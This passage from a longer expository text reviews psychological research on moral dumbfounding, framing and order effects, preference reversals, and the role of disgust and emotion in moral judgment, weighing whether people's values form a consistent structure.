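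The researchers interviewed these four. One woman withdrew her verdict, and another changed her mind and said that breaking a norm could be wrong even if it harmed no one. A man said he had only meant to report what society thinks. Another man admitted that his answers conflicted but changed none of them. The researchers therefore counted only him as dumbfounded, which is one student in 53, or just under 2 percent.

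Dividing by 53 makes dumbfounding look rarer than it was, because 39 of the students had a reason to condemn the siblings and so couldn't have counted as dumbfounded. Of the 14 without a reason, four condemned the act at first, and one of them still had no reason to after the interviews. The same figures give the structure view some support, though, because 32 of the other 39 condemned the siblings. Most students' verdicts therefore agreed with their principles and their beliefs about the facts. As with Haidt's reply to Turiel about abortion, this agreement doesn't show whether the verdicts or the principles and beliefs came first.

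*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of online course notes, raises another objection, which is that Royzman and colleagues used only the story of the siblings, Julie and Mark, and so didn't test a prediction the Virginia researchers had made. The Virginia researchers predicted that students would be dumbfounded more often by the harmless stories than by the story of Heinz, who steals a drug for his wife. Their students did make more unsupported declarations, such as "it's just wrong", about Julie and Mark than about Heinz.

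### Endorsing, stating and applying a reason

*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) repeated the interviews with four stories, recording admissions of having no reason (17 percent) separately from unsupported declarations (9 percent). When a computer replaced the interviewer, 20 percent of a college sample and 16 percent of an online sample admitted having no reason. Including unsupported declarations raised these rates to 32 and 24 percent.

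Researchers disagree about whether a declaration such as "incest is wrong" counts as a reason. Royzman and colleagues think it states a rule, from which the verdict on Julie and Mark follows, while McHugh and colleagues think it only puts the intuition into words. How much else the rule covers matters to whether values are derivable, because the accident view predicts a separate rule for each kind of act.

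McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, objected to how Royzman and colleagues decided who had a reason. They imagined two friends discussing what to do one afternoon. One doesn't want to swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. The other adds that the beach will be full because of a surfing competition, and the first replies, "Yeah exactly!" He endorses this reason but had already decided without it. McHugh and colleagues proposed two stricter tests of whether people base a judgment on a reason: whether they state it before anyone suggests it, and whether they apply it to other cases.

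They tried these tests in three online studies. People read about Julie and Mark, explained their verdict in their own words and read counterarguments. They then said either that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second answer as dumbfounded. The studies also included the questions about harm and norms that Royzman and colleagues had used.

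The second and third studies included three more questions to test whether people applied the harm principle elsewhere. Participants rated the behaviour of two people who do something that could harm either of them, and said whether boxing was wrong and whether contact sports such as rugby were wrong. Only one of the second study's 111 participants endorsed the harm principle, stated it and applied it in all three answers.

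The number of dumbfounded people depended on whom the researchers left out for having a reason:

| People included in the count | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Only people who endorsed neither harm nor a norm as a reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Also people who endorsed a reason but hadn't stated it | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
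| Also people who endorsed and stated harm as a reason but didn't apply it elsewhere | Not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

McHugh and colleagues have good evidence that endorsing a reason isn't enough to show that a person's judgement is based on it. In each study, more than half of the people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour (66 of 125 in the third study) had endorsed harm or a norm as a reason to condemn it.

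The questions about sport are much less convincing. Hardly anyone believes the principle they test, that it is wrong for two people to do anything that might cause harm. A person can think that siblings shouldn't risk their relationship for one night's fun and still enjoy rugby, because players accept the risk of a broken collarbone, while the damage to a family may be permanent. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about particular kinds of harm. Their result counts against one crude principle, but it doesn't show that people who mentioned harm were making it up.

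The row with the strictest exclusions, which may be the most informative, leaves out everyone who endorsed either reason. Of the 84 people in McHugh and colleagues' largest study, 9 still said that the act was wrong but they couldn't think why. Interviews might have reduced that number, as they did for Royzman and colleagues. But McHugh and colleagues point out that those interviews put people under pressure to look consistent, and Royzman and colleagues had themselves blamed dumbfounding on social pressure. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, but much less common than the 68 percent found in Virginia.

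### Risk as a reason

An interviewer who insists that nobody was harmed hasn't answered someone who objects to the risk. We blame a drunk driver who gets home safely because he could have killed someone. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) argue that people may likewise condemn Julie and Mark for the risk they took, since the couple couldn't know beforehand that all would go well. This fits the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, in which the most popular reason on the list was that the act could have harmed the siblings emotionally.

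Stanley and colleagues changed the siblings to first cousins so that fewer people would give the harshest possible rating. In a sample of 238 people, those who thought harm more likely also thought the act more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64. For a story about Jennifer, a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a donated body, the correlation was 0.42. In their later studies, people who felt more disgust also saw more risk and condemned the act more, so we can't tell from these correlations whether people were responding to the risk or to their disgust.

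The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 636 people. Some read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read three irrelevant ways events could have gone differently, such as the couple staying in the mountains. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the wrongness of the cousins' behaviour at 5.04 on average after reading the harmful possibilities and 4.57 after reading the irrelevant ones. For Jennifer, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11.

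People evidently respond to at least one relevant reason, so their judgments aren't purely revulsion. But mentioning a risk increased condemnation only slightly, and most of it was already there. People may have thought of the risks themselves, or their condemnation may have had another source. The experiment also didn't ask anyone to justify a verdict, so it can't show that the people other researchers called dumbfounded had risk in mind.

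### China, India, the Middle East and North Africa

Until recently, all the evidence came from Western samples. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave four stories to 42 students in China, 181 people from India and 253 people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The Chinese and Indian samples read the stories of Julie and Mark, Jennifer, Heinz and the footbridge. The researchers replaced the two most offensive stories for the third sample with one about a family that eats its dead dog and one about a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week.

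In China, 50 percent of the sample said at least once that an act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. In India 49 percent did, and in the third sample 39 percent. These figures look high compared with the earlier ones because each person had up to four chances to give this answer. For single stories, the rates ranged from 9 to 31 percent, though among a further 123 Chinese students who read only about Jennifer, the rate was 38 percent. All the samples consisted largely of students and graduates, so they aren't representative of their countries.

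People said they couldn't think of a reason more often for the footbridge case than for Julie and Mark (26 versus 18 percent in India, and 21 versus 17 percent in China). That is strange if choosing this answer means having no reason, since anyone can say that pushing a man off a bridge is wrong because it kills him. The broken promise is just as odd. Most of the third sample saw nothing wrong with it, but 22 of the 66 people who did said they couldn't think of a reason, even though the son had given his word.

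These people had just read a series of arguments against the usual reasons, so they probably meant that they couldn't think of a reason that would survive them. Someone who knows that pushing the man would kill him, but can't explain why that matters more than five other deaths, is in the same position as the philosophers who have argued about the trolley problem since 1967. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have had reasons they weren't confident in, but think the option's plain wording makes this unlikely. They think the results support their theory that people often learn through repetition to classify acts as wrong, without discussing why.

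### What a missing reason can tell us

When someone condemns an act and can't say why, they may have no reason, they may have one they can't put into words, or the questioner may have ruled it out. Royzman and colleagues showed that people do suppress reasons a questioner rules out, because the students they studied named reasons before the questioner rebutted them and still believed the act was harmful afterward. An interviewer's presence can't entirely explain why people say they have no reason, since people also said this when they were alone with an online survey. But the survey question was how there could be anything wrong with an act that harmed nobody, and that wording discourages people from mentioning harm almost as firmly as an interviewer would.

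The Virginia researchers may also have ruled out reasons that weren't about harm. Their interviewer told students that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. But Haidt and others later developed a questionnaire that measures purity as a moral concern, partly by asking whether people should avoid disgusting acts that harm no one. The Virginia researchers also counted students as dumbfounded if they kept refusing to drink juice that had briefly held a sterilized cockroach, even though not wanting to feel sick is a good reason to refuse a drink.

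In a simpler example, Royzman and colleagues told 26 students about a woman who cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. Most saw nothing wrong. The few who thought it was wrong said the flag stood for their country's history and deserved respect, so assuring them that nobody was hurt wouldn't have answered their objection.

It is hard to tell whether someone has a reason they can't express or has no reason at all. The largest experiment on dumbfounding offers some evidence but doesn't settle the question. In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) studied 1,686 people and gave some of them a cognitive load, a second task that takes up part of a person's attention. People under load gave fewer reasons and were dumbfounded more often, but their judgments didn't change. According to the course notes, the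 data for the Julie and Mark scenario alone were inconclusive, possibly because the sample was still too small.

Some of the people who gave no reason under load would therefore have given one if they had been able to concentrate. They might have remembered the reason behind their judgment or invented one. Haidt's theory predicts this result, but so does the theory that people judge by principles that take effort to recall. The experiment does show that people can reach their usual judgments while too busy to explain them, as one would expect of moral intuitions.

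Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities here by predicting people's answers, as they could for Ana's conflicts of duty. They could ask people who can't explain their verdict on Julie and Mark about siblings who grew up apart, adopted siblings, cousins and an infertile couple. If one rule predicted their answers, these people would have a principle they can't state, as theorists of a moral grammar expect. Researchers didn't try this in any of these studies, because they looked for the reason in what people said.

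People's verdicts hardly changed. In the study of 502 people, 379 condemned the siblings at first, and only 27 of them stopped after reading the counterarguments. Someone who doesn't believe that the act was harmless, or who objects to it on other grounds, has no need to change their verdict, so this apparent stubbornness doesn't necessarily favour the accident view.

The stories are a poor sample of the moral judgments people make. Most of the experiments used Julie and Mark, and most of the other stories also describe shocking acts that supposedly hurt nobody. Researchers wrote them so that the usual reasons wouldn't apply, and people rarely discuss such acts, so they have had little practice explaining what is wrong with them. Generalizing from these stories could be like testing only irregular verbs and concluding that English has no rules for the past tense. Results vary widely even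 among taboo stories. Stanley and colleagues cite an earlier study by Haidt and Hersh in which between 7 and 60 percent of people were dumbfounded, depending on the story and on their politics.

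## Experiments that change the wording, the order or the way of asking

Psychologists can test whether someone's values are consistent without asking for their reasons. They ask the same question in two ways and compare the answers. A framing effect occurs when people judge the same options differently because the wording is different.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first of two programmes would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would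 die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72 percent of people favoured the programme with a certain outcome when they read about lives saved, but only 22 percent did when they read about deaths.

Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But suppose the same 100 people had seen both versions and answered each one as these groups did. Let b be the number who choose the sure programme both times. Then 72 − b people choose it only when they read about lives saved, and 22 − b choose it only when they read about deaths. The number who answer inconsistently is:

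(72 − b) + (22 − b) = 94 − 2b

Since b can be anything from 0 to 22, between 50 and 94 people would answer inconsistently. These are the two extremes:

| Choices by 100 people | Fewest inconsistent | Most inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Sure programme both times | 22 | 0 |
| Sure programme only for "saved" | 50 | 72 |
| Sure programme only for "die" | 0 | 22 |
| Risky programme both times | 28 | 6 |

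The experiment shows a serious failure of consistency, but comparing separate groups can't show how many people it affects. Half the participants might have a preference that survives the change of wording, or hardly any might. The experiment also doesn't measure stability, because nobody answered the same version twice.

### How many people change their answers

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without supporting arguments. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that their reliability depends on how often framing changes people's answers. She estimates this by comparing groups who saw different framings. If 90 percent of people call an act right under one wording and 20 percent do under another, she infers that 70 percent would have changed their answer. In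 the experiments she collected, the difference averaged about 20 percentage points, so she concludes that people would have given the same judgment under either framing about 80 percent of the time.

In one of these experiments, by Haidt and Jonathan Baron, people read about Nick, who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Among those who first read about Nick lying to a stranger, 88 percent thought it was worse to lie to a friend. Among those who first read about him lying to a friend, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order decided 22 percent of the answers, but this is the lowest figure the results allow. If nobody would have disagreed in both orders, the figure would be 46 percent, the sum of the 12 percent who disagreed in the first group and the 34 percent who disagreed in the second.

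Demaree-Cotton gets the lower figure by assuming that nobody changes their answer in the opposite direction to the group. McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues object that a difference between groups isn't the probability that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame. Even if 80 percent were right, it would be less impressive than it sounds, because someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would agree with themselves half the time. Demaree-Cotton's better argument is that most of these experiments use strange and difficult dilemmas. She expects framing to matter less for everyday questions on which people have strong opinions.

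To find out how many people change their answers, researchers have to show both versions of a question to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this with four types of framing effect. They concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some, but not all, moral judgments.

In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), researchers gave 1,313 people five pairs of morally equivalent cases and asked them to judge each case on a six-point scale. People gave different answers to the two cases in 62 percent of the pairs. The researchers counted any difference as an inconsistency. The answers in the inconsistent pairs differed by about 1.7 points on average, so at least three in ten of those pairs must have differed by a single point. Some people would probably move by a point if they judged the same case twice,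 so instability in their answers may account for part of the 62 percent.

### How large framing effects are

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive descriptions, such as lives saved, with negative ones, such as lives lost. In experiments that gave each description to a separate group, the average effect was d = 0.50. This statistic is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.50 means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 69 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

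Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and small studies with weak effects were missing from the collection. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical results to balance the published ones. The average effect then fell to 0.22, which means the average person in one group would score higher than about 59 percent of the other group. Tversky and Kahneman's original result is about 1.2 on the same scale, so it is a poor guide to how much wording usually matters.

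The average also comes mostly from one problem, since about 85 percent of the results that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario used the disease problem or a variation on it. Demaree-Cotton left this problem out of her own survey because asking which programme people favour isn't the same as asking which is morally right. The questions do differ, but it is hard to see what people would base their choice on if not the value of the lives at stake. Scenarios in which nobody's life was at risk produced an average effect of 0.43 before the correction, not significantly different from the 0.51 for matters of life and death.

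A typical framing effect is therefore modest. It can change which side has a majority when opinion is closely divided, but it is too small to suggest that people have no moral views before they hear the question.

### The order of the cases

People also judge a case differently depending on what they have just read. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. All of them rated a version of the trolley case, in which someone flips a switch, and a version of the footbridge case, in which someone either pushes a man into the path of a runaway boxcar or pulls a lever to drop him through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

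On average, people rated flipping the switch 3.2 (slightly good) when that case came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The rating for pushing the man changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. A survey of earlier experiments, *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, describes a similar pattern, in which people readily make their later judgments stricter but not more lenient.

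A desire to be consistent may produce this effect. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to save five may notice that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and so judge flipping the switch more harshly. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 45 percent of people rated pushing and switching the same when the switch came second, compared with 24 percent when it came first. *Framing Effects*, a page of online course notes, mentions a related explanation by Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann, that one case draws attention to part of the causal structure of another. If that is right, people have learned something from the comparison.

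But this only partly defends the structure view. If a person's verdict on the switch followed from a principle they already held, the order of the cases shouldn't affect it. The order effect therefore counts against derivability as well as consistency, at least for the switch. The verdict on pushing seems to have a more stable basis.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked people about the principles themselves. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. Pushing the man and dropping him are equivalent under this doctrine, because his body stops the boxcar either way. Yet among people without philosophy degrees, 60 percent of those who had read about pushing endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50 percent of those who had read about dropping. Pushing seems much worse than flipping a switch, and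 some people apparently adopted the doctrine to explain the difference.

This is the kind of reasoning Haidt described, but the evidence is mixed. Philosophers showed a smaller difference that could easily have been chance. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the cases in one order and 46 percent after reading them in the other. This effect did not appear in the new study.

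Philosophers' answers also change with the wording, even on well-known problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers versions of the disease problem, and 79 percent chose the risky option when they read about deaths, compared with 32 percent when they read about lives saved. Among academics who weren't philosophers, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and think about other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. Expertise in these problems or a stable prior opinion about them didn't reduce the effects either.

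This last result suggests that people with stable opinions can still judge cases inconsistently. A philosopher may well have held the same view of the trolley problem for twenty years and still rate the switch case differently after reading about the footbridge. But the philosophers were reporting their own stability, and people may overestimate how settled their opinions are.

Horvath and Wiegmann found a few signs that expertise helps in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, which tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framings. In one case, Carl can divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman significantly affected laypeople's agreement that he should do so, but not philosophers'. But the framing of the disease problem affected both groups, and the philosophers' advantage across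 all five cases wasn't statistically significant.

### Preference reversals and constructed preferences

Researchers can keep the description of the options the same and change only how people answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between gambles and to put a price on each. Some people chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, a pattern called preference reversal.

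Suppose Ana can have one of two lottery tickets. The first has a 90 percent chance of winning 10 euros, and the second has a 10 percent chance of winning 95 euros. She chooses the first. But when a friend asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each ticket, she says 8 euros for the first and 12 euros for the second. Her answers form a cycle that no utility function can represent. She prefers the first ticket to the second, thinks the second is as good as 12 euros, prefers 12 euros to 8, and thinks 8 euros is as good as the first ticket.

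One explanation is that Ana had no preference about the tickets until somebody asked, so she had to construct one. Naming a price would have drawn her attention to the prizes, while choosing would have drawn it to her chances of winning. *Framing Effects* quotes a stronger claim by Kahneman, that in some cases "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". If so, it would be pointless in those cases to ask which wording reveals what the person really thinks. The course notes conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say whether Kahneman is right about ethical judgments.

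People can have ordered values even if they construct their answers when asked. Most people have to work out 17 times 24, but they get the same result by any correct method because arithmetic has a structure. On the structure view, people can construct moral judgments from their principles in the same way. Constructed judgments count against this view only if equivalent methods lead people to different answers.

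Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, tested this in three studies totalling 500 people. They invented a cancer and nine pairs of treatment programmes for it. In each pair, one programme saved more patients but left them with an unpleasant symptom, such as mouth sores or migraines. The other saved fewer patients but eliminated the symptom. People had to say which was more ethical to fund, using one of three methods:

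- **Choice:** They picked one of the two programmes.
- **Rating:** They rated how ethical each programme was.
- **Matching:** They filled in a missing survival rate so that the two programmes would be equally ethical.

Suppose one programme saves 48 percent of patients but leaves them with sores, while a second saves 44 percent without sores. In a matching task, the researchers leave out the 44 and ask people to fill in the number that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who fills in 46 prefers the first programme, because the second saves fewer patients than they think it would need to be as good. If they fill in 40, they prefer the second.

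In the first study, each person used one method. On average, people who matched preferred the programme that saved more lives in 85 percent of pairs, compared with 60 percent for people who chose or rated. Matching requires people to put a number on the trade-off between survival and suffering, which probably makes them pay more attention to survival. An AI system that learned from people's ratings would put more weight on comfort than one that learned from their matching answers.

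In the second study, 138 students did the matching task and either the choice or the rating task, about two weeks apart. They preferred the more effective programme in 59 percent of pairs when matching and 44 percent when choosing or rating. Students reversed their preferences more often than this 15-point difference suggests, because reversals in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Depending on the symptom, 24 to 33 percent of the students reversed their preference in the direction the researchers expected, and another 13 to 22 percent reversed it the other way. Altogether, 40 to 51 percent reversed their preference on any given pair.

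Demaree-Cotton assumed that no one would switch in the unexpected direction, as these students did. Her method would have counted only the difference between the two kinds of reversal and missed more than half of the inconsistency. But we can't attribute all of the inconsistency to the method of asking. No group did the same task twice, so some students may have changed their minds or forgotten what they thought. That could explain reversals in both directions, but the surplus in one direction is evidence that the method of asking affected the answers.

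In the third study, everyone rated the programmes, either side by side or one at a time. With eczema as the symptom, people who saw both programmes together rated the more effective one 6.73 and the other 5.27 on a nine-point scale. People who saw them separately rated them 5.88 and 5.86. A survival rate is hard to judge without another to compare it with, but anyone can tell that eczema is unpleasant. These figures exclude about half the participants, who failed a comprehension check, but including them made little difference.

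Participants in these studies changed how much weight they gave survival and comfort, which they could do while still believing that both matter. Ross had no formula for weighing duties, and Lemli and Landy's results suggest that the weights depend partly on how the question is asked. Anyone hoping to derive Ana's next decision from her previous ones would therefore also need to know how she will be asked. However, the treatments were new to the participants, and Lemli and Landy acknowledge that people's preferences are steadier on matters they have considered many times.

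### Equivalent wordings and different information

A listener can learn different things from logically equivalent sentences. Critics including Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie make this objection, as McDonald and colleagues note. A doctor who tells a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation may be recommending it, while a doctor who says that 10 percent die may be warning the patient. The two signs in the lamp shop could also convey different messages. "Surcharge" suggests that the cash price is the normal one and the owner is penalizing people who pay by card. Ana might be objecting to that message, in which case she hasn't contradicted herself.

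David Mandel applies a similar argument to the disease problem. People may understand "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the sure programme could save more than 200 people under the first wording and let more than 400 die under the second, so it is reasonable to choose it only under the first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Their participants answered two problems, one about lives saved and one about deaths. If people had responded only to the meaning of the words, the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem as on the first. Instead, people's second answers moved towards the answers others gave when they saw the opposite wording first. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

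The objection still has some force, because people might both have understood the words as Mandel suggests and have tried to make their second answer agree with their first. McDonald and colleagues say that researchers have to examine each pair of wordings separately. The objection applies less easily to Lemli and Landy's experiments, where the descriptions were almost identical and only the task changed. It doesn't apply to order effects unless the earlier case tells people something about the later one.

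Another defence is that verdicts shift but intuitions about which features of a case matter are steadier. Someone might be unsure whether to push the man off the bridge but have no doubt that his death counts against it. The philosopher James Andow tested such intuitions by changing the order of the cases and whether the question was about the reader or another person. He found them relatively resistant to framing. If this holds up, people may have a fairly stable list of things that matter, even though the weight they give each one varies. That would support the pluralist form of the structure view, but such a list leaves many verdicts open.

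### Stable intuitions that contradict one another

Psychologists once saw framing as part of a larger pattern in which trivial things, such as a dirty desk, could change people's moral judgments. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, points out that much of the research on such influences has failed to replicate, as have many experiments on disgust, while framing effects have held up well. He concludes that framing needs a different explanation, which may be that people's intuitions are stable but contradict one another.

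Joshua Knobe finds that he has three intuitions about the disease problem:

1. When the problem is about lives saved, the sure programme is the right choice.
2. When the problem is about deaths, the risky programme is the right choice.
3. The right choice can't be different in the two cases.

These intuitions can't all be true, but Knobe has all of them at once and none of them wavers. He compares this to a visual illusion, which doesn't go away when we learn that it is an illusion. People's intuitions about moral luck conflict in the same way. We blame a reckless driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely, but we also think that luck alone shouldn't affect how much blame a person deserves. *Conflicting Intuitions* (Knobe, 2026) connects research on several such questions to the peculiar way traditional philosophical problems confuse us.

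If Knobe is right, framing effects count against the consistency of people's values but not against their stability. They would also count against derivability, because principles that capture all three intuitions will contradict one another, like those of Ana's brother. But the third intuition is a general principle, that similar cases deserve similar treatment, and it gives people a reason to revise the other two.

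Many people revise inconsistent judgments when they get the chance. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants judged the cases a second time and fully resolved 46 percent of their inconsistencies, left 30 percent unchanged and made 7 percent worse. They resolved 52 percent when both cases appeared on one screen and 38 percent when the cases appeared separately. Asking them directly whether their first answers were consistent made no clear further difference. Some people noticed a contradiction and kept it anyway, as one would expect if it resembled an illusion that persists after people recognize it. But someone who corrects an answer may still feel the pull of the old one, so these results can't show whether the underlying intuitions changed.

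Knobe's main evidence about the disease problem is his own reaction to it, and other people may not share all three intuitions. Researchers could test his view by giving the same people each wording twice, several weeks apart. If he is right, people will give the same answer each time they see the same wording, even those who give opposite answers to the two wordings. If people construct a new preference each time, their answers to the same wording will often change.

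## Experiments and clinical cases on emotion

Even if people's intuitions are as stable as Knobe suggests, they could be feelings that have little to do with the case. Most people feel something when they hear about a cruel act, but psychologists disagree about what the feeling does. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, distinguish three claims:

- Emotion follows judgment. Ana decides that a theft was wrong and then gets angry about it.
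- Emotion strengthens judgment. Ana already thinks the theft was wrong, and a bad smell in the room makes her judge it more harshly.
- Emotion produces judgment. Ana sees nothing wrong with an act until a pang of disgust makes her condemn it.

The first claim is compatible with both views of values. If the second is true, feelings make judgments less exact, but a person's principles could still determine which acts the person condemns. Only the third supports the accident view, because it would mean that a feeling unconnected with the person's other values could make an act seem wrong.

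### Hypnosis, bad smells and a dirty desk

To test the second and third claims, researchers need a feeling unrelated to the act being judged. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotized 64 people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, and to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for some people and "often" for others. Everyone then rated six stories about wrongdoing, three of which contained their word. In one story, for example, a corrupt congressman either "takes bribes" or is "often bribed", depending on the version. Among the 45 people who forgot the instruction, the average wrongness rating was 73.9 out of 100 when the word was present and 64.7 when it was absent.

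In a second experiment with 63 people, the difference shrank to about four points and was significant in only one of two statistical tests. The experiment also included a story about Dan, a student who chooses discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. People rated the wrongness of his conduct at 2.7 when the story didn't contain their word and 14.0 when it did. One wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something."

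Dan's story is the best-known evidence that emotion can produce a moral judgment. But it is a single story, and the average rating of 14 is still close to "not at all morally wrong". Such a low average suggests that a few people condemned Dan while most overruled their disgust.

In the four experiments of *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues had people judge wrongdoing near a foul smell, at a filthy desk, after writing about a disgusting experience, or after watching a man search a filthy toilet in the film *Trainspotting*. Disgust made their judgments harsher in every experiment, though in the last three only for people who pay close attention to their own bodies.

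### Replications and meta-analyses

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect was d = 0.11, which means that the average person who felt disgust judged more harshly than about 54 percent of those who didn't. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published results for missing studies, the effect was −0.01.

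Even 0.11 may overstate the effect of disgust on moral judgment. Someone who has to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and a viewer of *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the drug addict in the toilet. Both would then disapprove of someone before reading the first story, and that disapproval, rather than disgust, may make their judgments harsher.

For acts that aren't wrong at all, like Dan's, Landy and Goodwin found an effect of 0.21, but they had only 13 studies, and the seven unpublished ones showed no significant effect. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* describes a more direct test, with 87 people in one experiment and 510 in another. The results were evidence that disgust made no difference, not merely a failure to find an effect.

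Tastes and smells had the largest effects in Landy and Goodwin's collection of studies. In one experiment, by Kendall Eskine and colleagues, 57 people drank a bitter herbal tonic, sweet fruit punch or water before judging how wrong the acts in six stories were. The tonic made judgments much harsher than water did (d = 1.09). In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues combined 11 repetitions of this experiment, with 1,137 people in all. Each laboratory had registered its plans in advance. The tonic still disgusted people, but the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. If disgust caused the small difference between the tonic and water, the sweet drink shouldn't have had a similar effect.

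In a newer meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) report a larger average effect than Landy and Goodwin did: 0.40 across 101 studies, using a statistic almost identical to d. Forty of those studies measured how easily people feel disgust in general, which can't show that disgust changed anyone's judgment. The other 61 still had an average effect of 0.30. But Salvo and colleagues included only published work, and they counted political attitudes and behaviour such as volunteering as well as moral judgments. They included Eskine's experiment but not the repetitions of it or the experiments on neutral acts. In seven studies that used disgusting surroundings, the effect was only 0.05. Landy and Goodwin's estimate is therefore the better guide to whether a stray feeling changes a moral judgment.

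New positive results still appear. In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 36 Chinese students judge the same six stories on three occasions while smelling strawberry, fish or plain water. The students condemned harmful acts more harshly when they smelled fish than when they smelled strawberry, but the smells didn't affect their judgments of impure acts such as drinking urine. Theories that connect disgust specifically with purity predict the reverse. The difference was between a bad smell and a pleasant one, so the strawberry may have made the students more lenient.

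People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people. But according to *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and sensitivity to disgust also predicts judgments unrelated to morality. Some people may simply react more strongly to everything.

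### Greene's dual-process model

The disgust experiments tested feelings that came from outside the case. Joshua Greene's dual-process model is about feelings that the act itself arouses, and he uses it to explain why most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man off the footbridge:

1. In both cases, people can work out that one death is better than five. This reasoning is slow and takes effort.
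2. Imagining pushing a man to his death also arouses a quick, automatic aversion. Imagining pulling a lever arouses much less.
3. At the lever, little opposes the calculation, so most people approve.
4. On the footbridge, the aversion conflicts with the calculation and usually wins. People who approve of pushing have to override it.

Greene and colleagues found support for the model when they scanned people's brains as they considered such dilemmas. Avramova and Inbar report that the footbridge case and others like it especially activated the medial frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate gyrus, two regions associated with emotion. The more active these regions were, the less likely people were to approve of the harmful act. According to *The Causal Role of Right Frontopolar Cortex in Moral Judgment*, other researchers have linked approval in difficult dilemmas to parts of the prefrontal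 cortex involved in self-control.

Brain scans are weak evidence that a feeling caused a verdict, because regions associated with emotion also do other things, such as working out what someone else is thinking. Researchers have therefore tried changing the feeling itself. People who had just watched a funny video were more willing to push the man, as one would expect if amusement counteracted the aversion. But elevation, the uplifting feeling of witnessing great virtue, is also pleasant, and it made people less willing. The idea that emotion and reasoning compete until one wins also doesn't easily explain why many people choose a compromise when researchers offer one.

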